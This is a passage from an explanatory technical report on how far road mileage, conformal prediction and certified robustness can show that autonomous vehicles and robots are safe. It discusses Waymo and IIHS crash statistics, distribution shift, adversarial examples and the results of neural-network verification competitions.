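| Prior confidence that the car meets the stricter goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 476 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |
| 95 percent | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10 and 90 percent, and the other two follow from the formula. An assessor who starts 95 percent confident does not need to test the car. The drop from RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million comes entirely from the belief that the car is probably a hundred times safer than a human driver. Driving 69 million miles does little to test that belief, since even a car as deadly as a human driver would have an almost even chance of completing them without a death. Under this prior, no amount of driving can support a claim stricter than *ε*.

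If one death occurs during testing, the least favourable prior gives the 90 percent to the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible, because a death is especially strong evidence against a nearly perfect car. Zhao and colleagues set this minimum at one death in 10<sup>15</sup> miles, and by their formula the company then needs about 1.6 billion miles to support the same claim. With a minimum of one death in 10<sup>12</sup> miles, the requirement falls to 0.9 billion. No feasible road test could establish which minimum is right.

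The method at least makes the assessor state the belief openly. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this belief on fallback systems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to justify beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars.

### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. These percentages imply about 3 serious crashes instead of 58, and about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024. Because 3 is such a small count, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes is wide, from about 85 to 99 percent,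 assuming the human benchmark is exact.

Large differences like these take far fewer miles to detect than small ones. By RAND's method, a fleet with a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that it is safer.

Waymo has driven close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet that has killed nobody, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It counts them among serious crashes, and says it has driven too few miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes alone.

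*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison of driverless cars with human drivers, made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Driverless-car companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. To allow for this, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers had on comparable roads (95 percent interval 60 to 75 percent). Crashes with non-fatal injuries were 81 percent less frequent (68 to 89 percent).

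The cars had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles. At the human rate in the same data, they would have had about 1.1, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. Ruling out the human rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. This is half of RAND's figure because Teoh and colleagues counted every vehicle involved in a fatal crash on urban roads other than freeways, while RAND counted deaths on all roads.

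The estimated reduction in injury crashes also depends on the human benchmark, including which streets are treated as comparable. Waymo puts the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues did neither, and their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's reduction in the city is large either way, at 90 percent by its own figures and about 76 percent by theirs.

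Estimates for smaller categories are much less certain. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate in Austin 3 percent higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher, based on three crashes, with an interval from 62 percent below the human rate to 269 percent above it. Waymo's longer record shows 86 percent fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

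Nearly half of the 64 crashed cars were empty, which helps explain why they injured fewer people. But Waymo points out that crashes in which an airbag inflated fell by about as much as injury crashes, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

Some critics object to the comparison with average drivers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls the safety of human drivers an "unlivable standard". Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate alone does not make a car safe, since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Crash counts also leave out harm without a collision, such as when a stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance during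 San Francisco's power cut.

### Changing software, roads and weather

The rule of three assumes that the probability of failure is the same for every mile and that one mile's outcome does not affect another's. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions may be false for real cars.

One reason is that Waymo keeps changing its software. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts six recalls of its fleet so far. Waymo combines the miles from all software versions, partly because splitting them up would leave too few for reliable statistics. But if an update made earlier miles irrelevant, the count would have to restart. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would then need 55 weeks without a death to reach 275 million miles, and would probably receive another update long before that.

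A bad update can also go unnoticed for a while. Waymo's figures imply about one serious crash every 90 million miles. If an update made such crashes ten times as frequent, a fleet would still have a 57 percent chance of driving 5 million miles without one.

Discarding all earlier miles after every small change would be too strict, because most of the software stays the same. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable first approximation if a simple, unchanging fallback prevents most accidents. Waymo says it evaluates each new version separately before release, so confidence in a new version depends on both that evaluation and the mileage.

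The roads can change too, and Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles on city streets gave little information about how its cars would handle a closed freeway lane. The company began offering freeway rides in November 2025, but its published crash comparison covers only surface streets. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes, according to the recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, reported 13 incidents in construction zones during April and May. In November, California ordered the company off the state's freeways (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

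Even conditions that do occur in the data may be too rare for a useful bound. Suppose it rains during 1 percent of a fleet's 275 million fatality-free miles. The 2.75 million rainy miles support a bound of about 109 deaths per 100 million miles in rain, a hundred times weaker than the overall bound. If the company expands to a rainier city, the overall bound no longer applies there. Waymo's data include hardly any driving in snow, because none of the cities covered gets much of it.

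Failures can also cluster. The seven cars that entered closed lanes on the same day ran the same driving software, so counting them as seven independent events would be misleading. Successes can cluster too. Suppose engineers tested the delivery robot's brake 100 times a day for 30 days without a failure, and the weather alone determined whether it worked. Every test on a given day would have the same result, so the 3,000 successes would count as only 30 independent tests. They would support a failure probability of at most about 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

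### Why mileage cannot bound the chance of a first attack

Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible new cause of serious crashes. The mileage calculation cannot cover these attacks, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

Let *F* be the set of situations in which the car's software fails, and *D*(*F*) the probability that ordinary driving produces one of them in a given mile. After *n* failure-free miles,

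$$D(F) \le \frac{3}{n} \quad\text{with 95 percent confidence.}$$

This bounds how often the car encounters a situation in *F*, but it doesn't show that *F* is empty. For example, suppose a pattern of marks makes the car misread a stop sign, and weather and dirt produce this pattern on one sign in a trillion. The fleet could drive 275 million miles without encountering it. An attacker who discovers the pattern can print it on a sticker, and the car then misreads every stop sign that has the sticker.

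The timing of an attack isn't random either. An attacker may have found a way into every car but be waiting until the fleet has driven 300 million miles, when an attack would do more damage. After 271 million miles, that fleet would have the same attack-free record as one that nobody will ever attack. Bayesian inference doesn't help, because the record is equally likely in both cases and so leaves the assessor's prior probabilities unchanged.

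Failure-free miles can bound the risk of an attack only if an attack is as likely in the next mile as in each mile already driven. An attacker who waits for the fleet to grow violates this assumption. The risk may even rise as the fleet and its record grow, since a larger fleet is a more attractive target.

A bound on the number of attacks would also be little help in estimating the damage, because an attacker who took over the update server could make the whole fleet fail from a common cause. A fleet can include thousands of cars, and Waymo's June recall involved nearly 4,000.

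Failed attacks provide some evidence that similar attacks will fail. If 300 unconnected vandals have each tried to blind a car's camera and none has caused a crash, the rule of three supports an upper bound of about 1 percent on the success rate of similar vandals. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker who studies those 300 failures before trying.

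## Prediction guarantees when conditions shift or an opponent chooses the data

Failure-free tests bound how often a whole system fails, but they don't give an error margin for a single prediction, such as where the delivery robot will stop if it brakes now. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, puts such a margin around the output of any predictor, including a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. The guarantee is statistical and requires future data to arise in the same way as the data used to set the margin. A new city or an attacker can break this assumption.

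### A margin from 99 errors

Suppose a program predicts where the robot will stop. Engineers record 99 stops that they did not use to build the program, and measure how far each prediction was from the true stopping point. They want an interval that contains the true point 90 percent of the time, so they sort the 99 errors and use the 90th smallest, say 0.4 m, as the margin on either side of a prediction. If the program then predicts a stop at 9.3 m, the interval runs from 8.9 to 9.7 m, short of the road at 10 m. If it predicts 9.7 m, the interval reaches 10.1 m, so the robot should brake sooner.

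With *n* past errors and a permitted error rate α, the rule and its guarantee are

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad \Pr\big[E_{n+1} \le E_{(k)}\big] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Here *E*<sub>*n*+1</sub> is the next error, *E*<sub>(*k*)</sub> is the *k*-th smallest past error, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.

The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. If every ordering of the 99 earlier errors and the next one is equally likely, the next error has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest of the 100. In that case, it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the earlier 99. This argument doesn't depend on the program's accuracy. A bad program produces larger errors and therefore a wider margin, but the coverage (the probability that the margin contains the truth) stays at 90 percent.

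Stricter coverage targets require more data. For 99 percent coverage, the engineers must use the largest of their 99 errors. For 99.9 percent, the rule requires the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which does not exist, so the engineers need at least 999 stops to get a finite margin.

### An average over situations

The 90 percent is an average over all the situations the robot meets. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, point out that it does not imply 90 percent coverage for each input. Suppose one stop in ten is on a steep street, and the 0.4 m margin holds for 95 percent of stops on flat streets but only 45 percent on steep ones. The average is still 90 percent, but the margin fails at more than half of the stops on steep streets. Engineers can calibrate a separate margin for steep streets, but only if they thought to record the slope.

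The 90 percent is also an average over possible sets of 99 stops. About 6 percent of such sets would produce a margin that covers less than 85 percent of future stops. Engineers who want 95 percent confidence that their own margin covers at least 90 percent of future stops can use a stricter rule. With 1,000 errors, one such rule sets the margin at the 939th smallest instead of the 901st.

### How a new city or an attack breaks the guarantee

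The rank argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that past and future data could be reordered without changing their joint probabilities. Independent stops on the same mix of streets satisfy it. If the operator moves the robots to a city where half the stops are on steep streets, the next error is more likely to be one of the largest. Coverage then falls to 70 percent, the average of 95 and 45, and the operator could not detect the drop from the original 99 errors.

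Even a deliberate attempt to recreate the old conditions can fail. Cauchois and colleagues cite researchers who followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks. Accuracy on the new test sets was lower than the published figures, by 3 to 15 percent for one benchmark and by more than 11 percent for the other.

An attacker can do much more damage. For an image classifier, conformal prediction produces a list of labels that should include the right one. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) calibrated such lists to 90 percent coverage in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*. Coverage fell to about 30 percent when they slightly altered the test images to mislead the classifier.

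A vehicle can also break exchangeability by changing its own behaviour, because people react to it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car. Data about them are not exchangeable with data from when the car accelerates.

### Reweighting for a known change

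If engineers know how the mix of situations will change, they can correct for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each past error a weight equal to the ratio of new to old probability for its situation:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}.$$

When steep streets go from 10 to 50 percent of stops, each error on a steep street gets a weight of 5. Flat streets go from 90 to 50 percent, so each error on a flat street gets a weight of 5/9. The margin is now the smallest one that contains errors with at least 90 percent of the total weight. That total includes the weight of the new stop, whose error is treated as infinite. This restores the guarantee of at least 90 percent coverage in the new city.

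Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary margins covered 90.2 percent of the test points on average. When they made some kinds of measurement more common in the test set, coverage dropped to 82.2 percent. Reweighting with the correct ratios raised it to 90.8 percent.

Coverage varied more from split to split after reweighting, because a few heavily weighted errors determine the margin. By a common rule of thumb, the robot's 99 weighted errors provide only about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones.

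The method requires the ratio to be known or accurately estimated. It also assumes that the robot's errors on a given kind of street stay the same, and that every situation in the new city could also occur in the old one. If the new city has cobbled streets and the old one had none, reweighting the old errors cannot account for errors on cobbles. Cauchois and colleagues add that changes of this limited kind are no more plausible in practice than others, especially when an unrecorded factor affects the outcome.

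### The worst distribution within a stated distance

Engineers who cannot describe the change may still be willing to assume a limit on its size. They can choose a margin that works for every distribution within a stated distance of the old one. Cauchois and colleagues measured this distance by an f-divergence, which compares the new and old probabilities of each outcome. They proved that the worst-case margin is an ordinary margin at a stricter level, so the engineers might, for example, use the 96th smallest error instead of the 90th.

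An f-divergence of this kind only allows outcomes that were already possible to become more or less frequent. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, also allow for new ones. In their model, every error may change by up to ε, and a fraction ρ of the errors may change by any amount. The margin becomes

$$E_{(k')} + \varepsilon, \qquad k' = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha+\rho) \rceil.$$

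With ε = 0.1 m and ρ = 0.05, the robot's margin is the 95th smallest error plus 0.1 m. Without the arbitrary changes, the next error would exceed this margin with probability at most 5 percent, and the arbitrary changes add at most another 5 percent.

If ρ reaches 10 percent, the rule gives no finite margin, since the arbitrary errors alone could use up the allowance. The move to the steeper city raises the share of errors above 0.4 m from 10 to 30 percent, so at least 20 percent of the errors must change. The method can cover this move only if ε is large enough that fewer than 10 percent of the errors change by more than ε. If errors on steep streets are much larger than on flat ones, ε must be large too, and the margin grows by the same amount. Reweighting needs no limit on how much the errors change, because it relies on knowing that only the mix of streets has changed.

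The guarantee holds only if the true change is within the stated limit, and calibration data from the old conditions can't show that it is. Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to estimate plausible changes from variation within the existing data, but they call it heuristic.

### Inputs that an attacker can change slightly

Gendler and colleagues consider an attacker who can change each input by a limited amount. Suppose no permitted change can raise the prediction error, or whatever score the method uses, by more than *M*. Then if the margin would have contained the truth for the unaltered input, a margin widened by *M* contains it for the altered one. Coverage therefore stays at 90 percent or more, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

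Suppose an attacker can shift the robot's position reading by up to 0.2 m, and the program predicts the stopping point by adding a fixed braking distance to that reading. The predicted stopping point moves by at most 0.2 m, so the engineers widen the margin from 0.4 to 0.6 m.

Finding *M* is much harder for a neural network, because its output may change sharply when a few pixels change. Gendler and colleagues average the score over many copies of the image with random noise added, which limits how much a small change to the image can affect the average. Proofs that a network's output stays the same under small image changes use the same technique. In tests, the lists of labels regained their 90 percent coverage but were longer.

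The proof assumed an exact average over all possible noise, but a program can only average a finite number of noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng showed in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) that the guarantee was invalid in practice because it ignored this sampling error. They corrected the proof, but the corrected method often listed every possible label, which meets the guarantee but gives no information. Further changes made the lists up to 16.9 times shorter on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 labels, which still leaves about 59 labels.

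The theorem also requires the unaltered inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration data. It therefore covers an attacker who tampers with whatever scene the robot encounters, but not one who chooses the conditions, such as by waiting for ice. An attacker may also corrupt the calibration data, which makes the margin too small. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) provides guarantees against bounded changes to either the inputs or the calibration data.

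### Adjusting the margin during use

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without any assumption about how the data arise. Their method checks each prediction against the true outcome and adjusts the next margin. It replaces the fixed error rate α with a working rate α<sub>*t*</sub>, which it updates by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

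Here err<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10 percent and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next margin. Each success raises the rate by 0.0005, which narrows the next margin.

For every sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent chooses, the number of misses *m* in the first *T* predictions stays close to its target α*T*:

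$$|m - \alpha T| \;\le\; 1 + \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}.$$

If the working rate starts at 10 percent, the right-hand side is 181 no matter how many predictions the method makes. After 1,000 predictions the miss rate could be as high as 28 percent, but after 10,000 it must be between 8.2 and 11.8 percent.

The proof relies on the working rate never going far outside the range from zero to one. If the rate falls below zero, the method makes the margin infinite, so the next prediction cannot miss and the rate rises again. If it goes above one, the margin is empty, so the next prediction must miss and the rate falls. Every miss beyond the target lowers the rate by a fixed amount, so the surplus of misses can't keep growing.

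Infinite margins have a practical cost. A robot that could end up anywhere has to stay where it is.

The guarantee also allows every miss to come at the worst moment. Suppose the robot repeatedly makes nine predictions on open pavement and then one at the edge of the road, and an attacker makes only the tenth one miss. The nine successes raise the working rate by 9 × 0.0005 = 0.0045, and the miss lowers it by the same amount. The working rate ends each round where it began, so the method never becomes more cautious. Every prediction at the edge of the road is wrong, but the long-run miss rate is still 10 percent, which satisfies the guarantee.

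Engineers can run a separate adjustment for predictions near the road, which limits misses there to about 10 percent in the long run, but the attacker can still time those misses for when a lorry is coming. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) similarly makes the guarantee hold separately for each margin size, though the guarantee still covers only an average over many predictions.

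According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025), a guarantee for each prediction is impossible without an assumption such as exchangeability, unless the margin includes every possible outcome. A method can also achieve a good long-run coverage rate without learning anything from the data. For example, it would achieve 90 percent coverage by giving an infinite margin nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time.

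The adjustment also depends on learning the true outcome after each prediction. If an attacker controls the position sensor that measures where the robot stopped, the method may record misses as successes, and the bound then applies only to the false record.

Protection against hostile sequences can make a method less accurate on ordinary data. A perfect margin, which misses with probability exactly 10 percent each time, would typically produce 100,000 misses in a million predictions, give or take 300. With the step size above, Gibbs and Candès's method never lets the count differ from 100,000 by more than 181, so it has to keep changing the margin to cancel out chance variation. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proved that a method can avoid most of this loss of accuracy if it allows deviations about as large as chance produces. Their algorithm uses the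 ordinary conformal margin and overrides it only when the count of misses is about to break its limit. Any method that enforces a substantially tighter limit must lose accuracy on ordinary data.

### Tests on simulated vehicles

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines two of these repairs in a simulated car that must avoid two other vehicles in a two-lane corridor. The car observes how fast the others move sideways, and a generative model produces artificial prediction errors for that kind of traffic. The planner sets its margin from these errors, then widens it to allow for the difference between the generative model and reality.

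Across ten test environments, the traffic became increasingly unlike the original data. When the car planned its whole route at the start, a margin based on the original data led to frequent safety violations. Using the artificial errors alone still left some violations. With the widened margins, the car met its 90 percent coverage target in all ten environments and almost never violated the safety limits. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when the margins were too small, so a safe run is weak evidence that the margin was valid.

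Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step. Generating 500 to 1,000 artificial errors raised this to as much as half a second. Rahaman and colleagues consider that fast enough for real-time use, but the simulation moved in steps of an eighth of a second, so a plan that took half a second would arrive four steps late. The guarantee also assumes that the planner always finds a route that satisfies the margins, but there may be no such route in dense traffic when the margins are wide.

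Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues studied a car whose driving changes how a pedestrian walks. They record the largest prediction error in each run and apply the conformal rule to these errors, which gives one margin for a whole encounter. Before the car changes its plan, they widen the margin by the size of the change times a constant that bounds how strongly the pedestrian can react. The car starts with a very cautious margin, gathers data on 1,000 runs, and then changes its plan a little.

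With this method, the margin shrank until it settled at about 0.78 in the simulation's units of distance, and coverage stayed at or above the 90 percent target. A margin measured once and never updated was smaller, at about 0.54, and let the car get closer to its goal, but coverage fell to almost zero. Remeasuring after each change without widening the margin in advance also brought coverage close to zero in the early rounds, though coverage recovered later.

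In a second simulation, with a quadcopter among five others, the margin shrank from 8 m to about 1 m. None of the methods caused a collision, even those without a valid guarantee, because the other quadcopters had learned to keep out of the way. The critical assumption in the first study is the constant that limits the pedestrian's reaction, and someone who deliberately jumps in front of the car may exceed that limit.

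*When World Models Lie* (2026) applies online adjustment to robots that plan with a learned model of what their actions will do. When the model's predictions have been wrong, the margin allowed for model error grows and the robot switches to its safety fallback earlier, which avoided a collision in one case study. The theorem limits the fraction of time steps at which the model's error exceeds the margin, but one of those steps could still come just before a collision. The theorem also still assumes that new journeys are exchangeable with the calibration journeys.

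### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A robot could also watch for inputs unlike its calibration data and stop when it meets one. The rank argument bounds the false alarm rate of such a detector. Suppose engineers score how unusual each of 999 familiar camera images looks. If the detector raises an alarm whenever a new image's score exceeds the 990th smallest of these, a new familiar image causes a false alarm with probability at most 1 percent.

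A 1 percent false alarm rate can still be too high. At ten images a second, it allows one false alarm every ten seconds on average. To guarantee an average of no more than one in an eight-hour day, the engineers would need about 288,000 calibration images. Each false alarm also stops the robot wherever it is, which may be dangerous.

No similar guarantee limits how often the detector misses something new. Any detector that doesn't raise an alarm at every image lets some pass. If a new kind of situation produces only images that pass, the detector misses it every time. For example, black ice can look like the wet pavement in the calibration data. An attacker with a copy of the detector can search for images that pass.

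Engineers can test for a kind of novelty if they can name it. If a detector recognises all 300 independently chosen snow scenes, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that its miss rate on similar scenes is at most about 1 percent. But this gives no bound for floods or for stickers on road signs. *Science of Safe AI* identifies a pressing need for guarantees that extend to threats not seen in training.

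Small changes are hard for every detector to catch. If new conditions alter only 5 percent of the images, the alarm rate can rise from 1 percent to at most 6 percent, so most images from the new conditions raise no alarm. Over 1,000 images, 60 alarms instead of 10 would be strong evidence of a change, but by then the robot would have been driving in the new conditions for some time.

A system that detects unfamiliar conditions also needs a safe response. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) tests a method on a simulated autonomous ship that meets other vessels in conditions outside its operating domain. The method updates the estimated probability of moving from one situation to another, and makes the ship stop before it enters the most dangerous situations. A fixed controller violated the safety requirements in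 all 20 test variants, while the adaptive one avoided violations in 14.

These requirements were very weak, however. One was only that the probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations stay below 95 percent. The method also depends on a list of situations and failures the designers drew up in advance. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that a system may be unable to detect that it has left its operating domain.

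## Certified robustness of neural networks

Some conformal margins withstand altered camera images, but they need a limit on how far a small image change can move the network's output. Certified robustness provides this kind of limit through a proof that a neural network's output stays the same for every input change within a stated set.

### Adversarial examples and certificates

Around 2013, two research groups independently found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a network mislabel it, even though a person sees no difference. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that they take little computation to produce but rarely arise by chance.

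A certificate for an image *x* gives a radius *r* such that

$$\|x' - x\| \le r \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x) \quad\text{for every } x'.$$

Here *f* is the label that the network assigns, and ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the size of the change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and researchers mostly measure size as either the largest change to any single value or the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

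The certificate also works for an image that an attacker has already altered. If the network's label is certified to radius *r* at the received image, and the attacker changed the image by no more than *r*, the network gives the original image the same label.

Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct. When the Starship robot in Tallinn misread a red light, a certificate could only have shown that it would also misread slightly different images of the same scene. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a network's label is both correct and certified for a given radius.

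### Carrying bounds through the layers

The first main method, bound propagation, works out what every unit of the network could output. Suppose the delivery robot reads a pedestrian light from two brightness values, *x*₁ for the red lamp and *x*₂ for the green one. Its network has two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2.$$

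The robot stops if *s* is positive. With *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0.2, the hidden units output 1.4 and 1.0, so *s* is 0.4 and the robot stops. Now let an attacker change each brightness value by up to 0.1. The simplest version of the method carries an interval through each layer:

1. The inputs lie between 0.7 and 0.9 for *x*₁, and between 0.1 and 0.3 for *x*₂.
2. The first hidden unit therefore outputs between 1.1 and 1.7, and the second between 0.8 and 1.2.
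3. The output *s* is at least 1.1 − 1.2 = −0.1.

Since this bound is negative, the method can't certify the decision to stop. But the bound combines two cases that can't both occur. The first unit outputs 1.1 only if *x*₁ is 0.7, and the second outputs 1.2 only if *x*₁ is 0.9.

Linear bounds avoid this by keeping each unit's output as a formula in the inputs. Both hidden units stay positive for all permitted inputs, so

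$$s = (2x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2) = x_1 - 2x_2 \ge 0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1.$$

The robot therefore stops no matter what the attacker does within the limit. In this example, intervals can certify robustness to changes of up to just under 0.08, and linear bounds to changes of up to just under 0.133. At 0.133, an attacker can actually bring *s* down to zero.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that, like an overestimated reachable set, either kind of bound includes every output the network can produce, so a property that holds for the whole range also holds for the network.

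Linear bounds become inexact when a unit's sum can be either positive or negative, because the output bends at zero. If the sum ranges from −1 to 1, the best straight line above the output allows a value of 0.5 where the true output is 0. This error builds up over many layers. A verifier can remove it by treating the positive and negative cases separately, since the unit is exactly linear in each. But each split can double the work, and 50 splits can produce about 10<sup>15</sup> cases. Modern verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which splits a unit only when the current bounds are too loose to determine whether the network is robust.

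### Noise and a majority vote

Randomised smoothing doesn't look inside the network at all. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turned any classifier into a new one that returns the label the original would most often give if Gaussian noise were added to the image. To certify the new classifier at an image, a program takes three steps:

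1. It classifies a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and picks the most frequent label.
2. It classifies a much larger number of fresh noisy copies and calculates a lower bound *p<sub>A</sub>* on the probability of that label.
3. If *p<sub>A</sub>* is above one half, it certifies the label with the radius below. Otherwise it abstains.

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

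Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p<sub>B</sub>* is an upper bound on the probability of any other label, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The program can always use *p<sub>B</sub>* = 1 − *p<sub>A</sub>*, which reduces the formula to σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p<sub>A</sub>*). With noise of 0.5 and a bound of 0.99,

$$R = 0.5 \times 2.326 \approx 1.16.$$

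The formula holds because a small shift of the image only slightly changes the distribution of its noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from a given shift. In the example, a label that starts with 99 percent of the votes keeps at least 91 percent after a shift of 0.5 and at least 63 percent after a shift of 1. It cannot lose its majority until the shift reaches 1.16. They also proved that these vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

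A Euclidean radius of 1.16 is small for a whole image. An attacker who spread a change of that size evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical test image would alter each value by less than one brightness step out of 255.

This certificate is statistical because the program can only estimate *p<sub>A</sub>* from a sample. Cohen and colleagues allowed each certificate a 0.1 percent chance of being false, so among 10,000 certified images, up to ten certificates could be false on average. At that level, 688 copies that all receive the same label support a lower bound of 0.99 on *p<sub>A</sub>*, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. With 100,000 copies, the radius would rise only from 1.16 to about 1.9, even if all of them received the same label.

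Unlike a conformal margin, this error rate doesn't depend on future images resembling past ones, because the program draws the noise itself. But it holds only if the attacker cannot predict the noise.

In 2019, certifying one image from the large photograph benchmark ImageNet took 110 seconds, long enough for the delivery robot to drive 220 m. Predicting a label from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a faster method that can certify small images on a Raspberry Pi. Cohen and colleagues also point out that an attacker can make the vote so close that the classifier usually abstains, which could halt a robot programmed to be cautious.

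### How large and how accurate certified networks are

Thirteen tools tried to settle 3,373 questions in the main track of the 2026 neural-network verification competition. For each question, a tool had limited time to prove a property of a network or find an input that violated it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108.

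The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, but only 18 questions were about it, and some let the attacker change just one pixel. Networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions had 300 units and five inputs. The vision transformers, a more modern design, had fewer than 80,000 parameters because their proposers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. The proposers of several benchmarks also removed questions that were too easy, so the 94 percent figure does not predict how often a tool would succeed on a robotaxi's network.

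The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues propose a longer-term goal of having verifiers produce proofs that a separate program could check. They add that many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, while real networks round their numbers, and this rounding can change the result in borderline cases.

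Networks that are easy to certify are usually less accurate on ordinary images. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured this in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They first trained a network on adversarial examples, a common defence that comes without proofs. They then used it as a teacher for a second network of the same design, which they also trained to keep its interval bounds tight:

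| Images | Largest change to any pixel value | Teacher's ordinary accuracy | Second network's ordinary accuracy | Second network's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

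These certified accuracies are close to the best reported for ordinary network designs. For the second row, Ladner and colleagues give 66.0 percent for a similar network, and for the third row, a specialised design reached 40.4 percent. Even so, a change of 8/255 is only 3 percent of the brightness range, and vision that is right about half the time is too unreliable for a deployed robot.

The teacher may still be the more robust network in practice. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, it withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.4 percent of images, compared with 68.4 percent for the second network. But the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images it tried on the teacher within 1,000 seconds each, so an engineer who chooses the teacher for its better test results gives up the proof.

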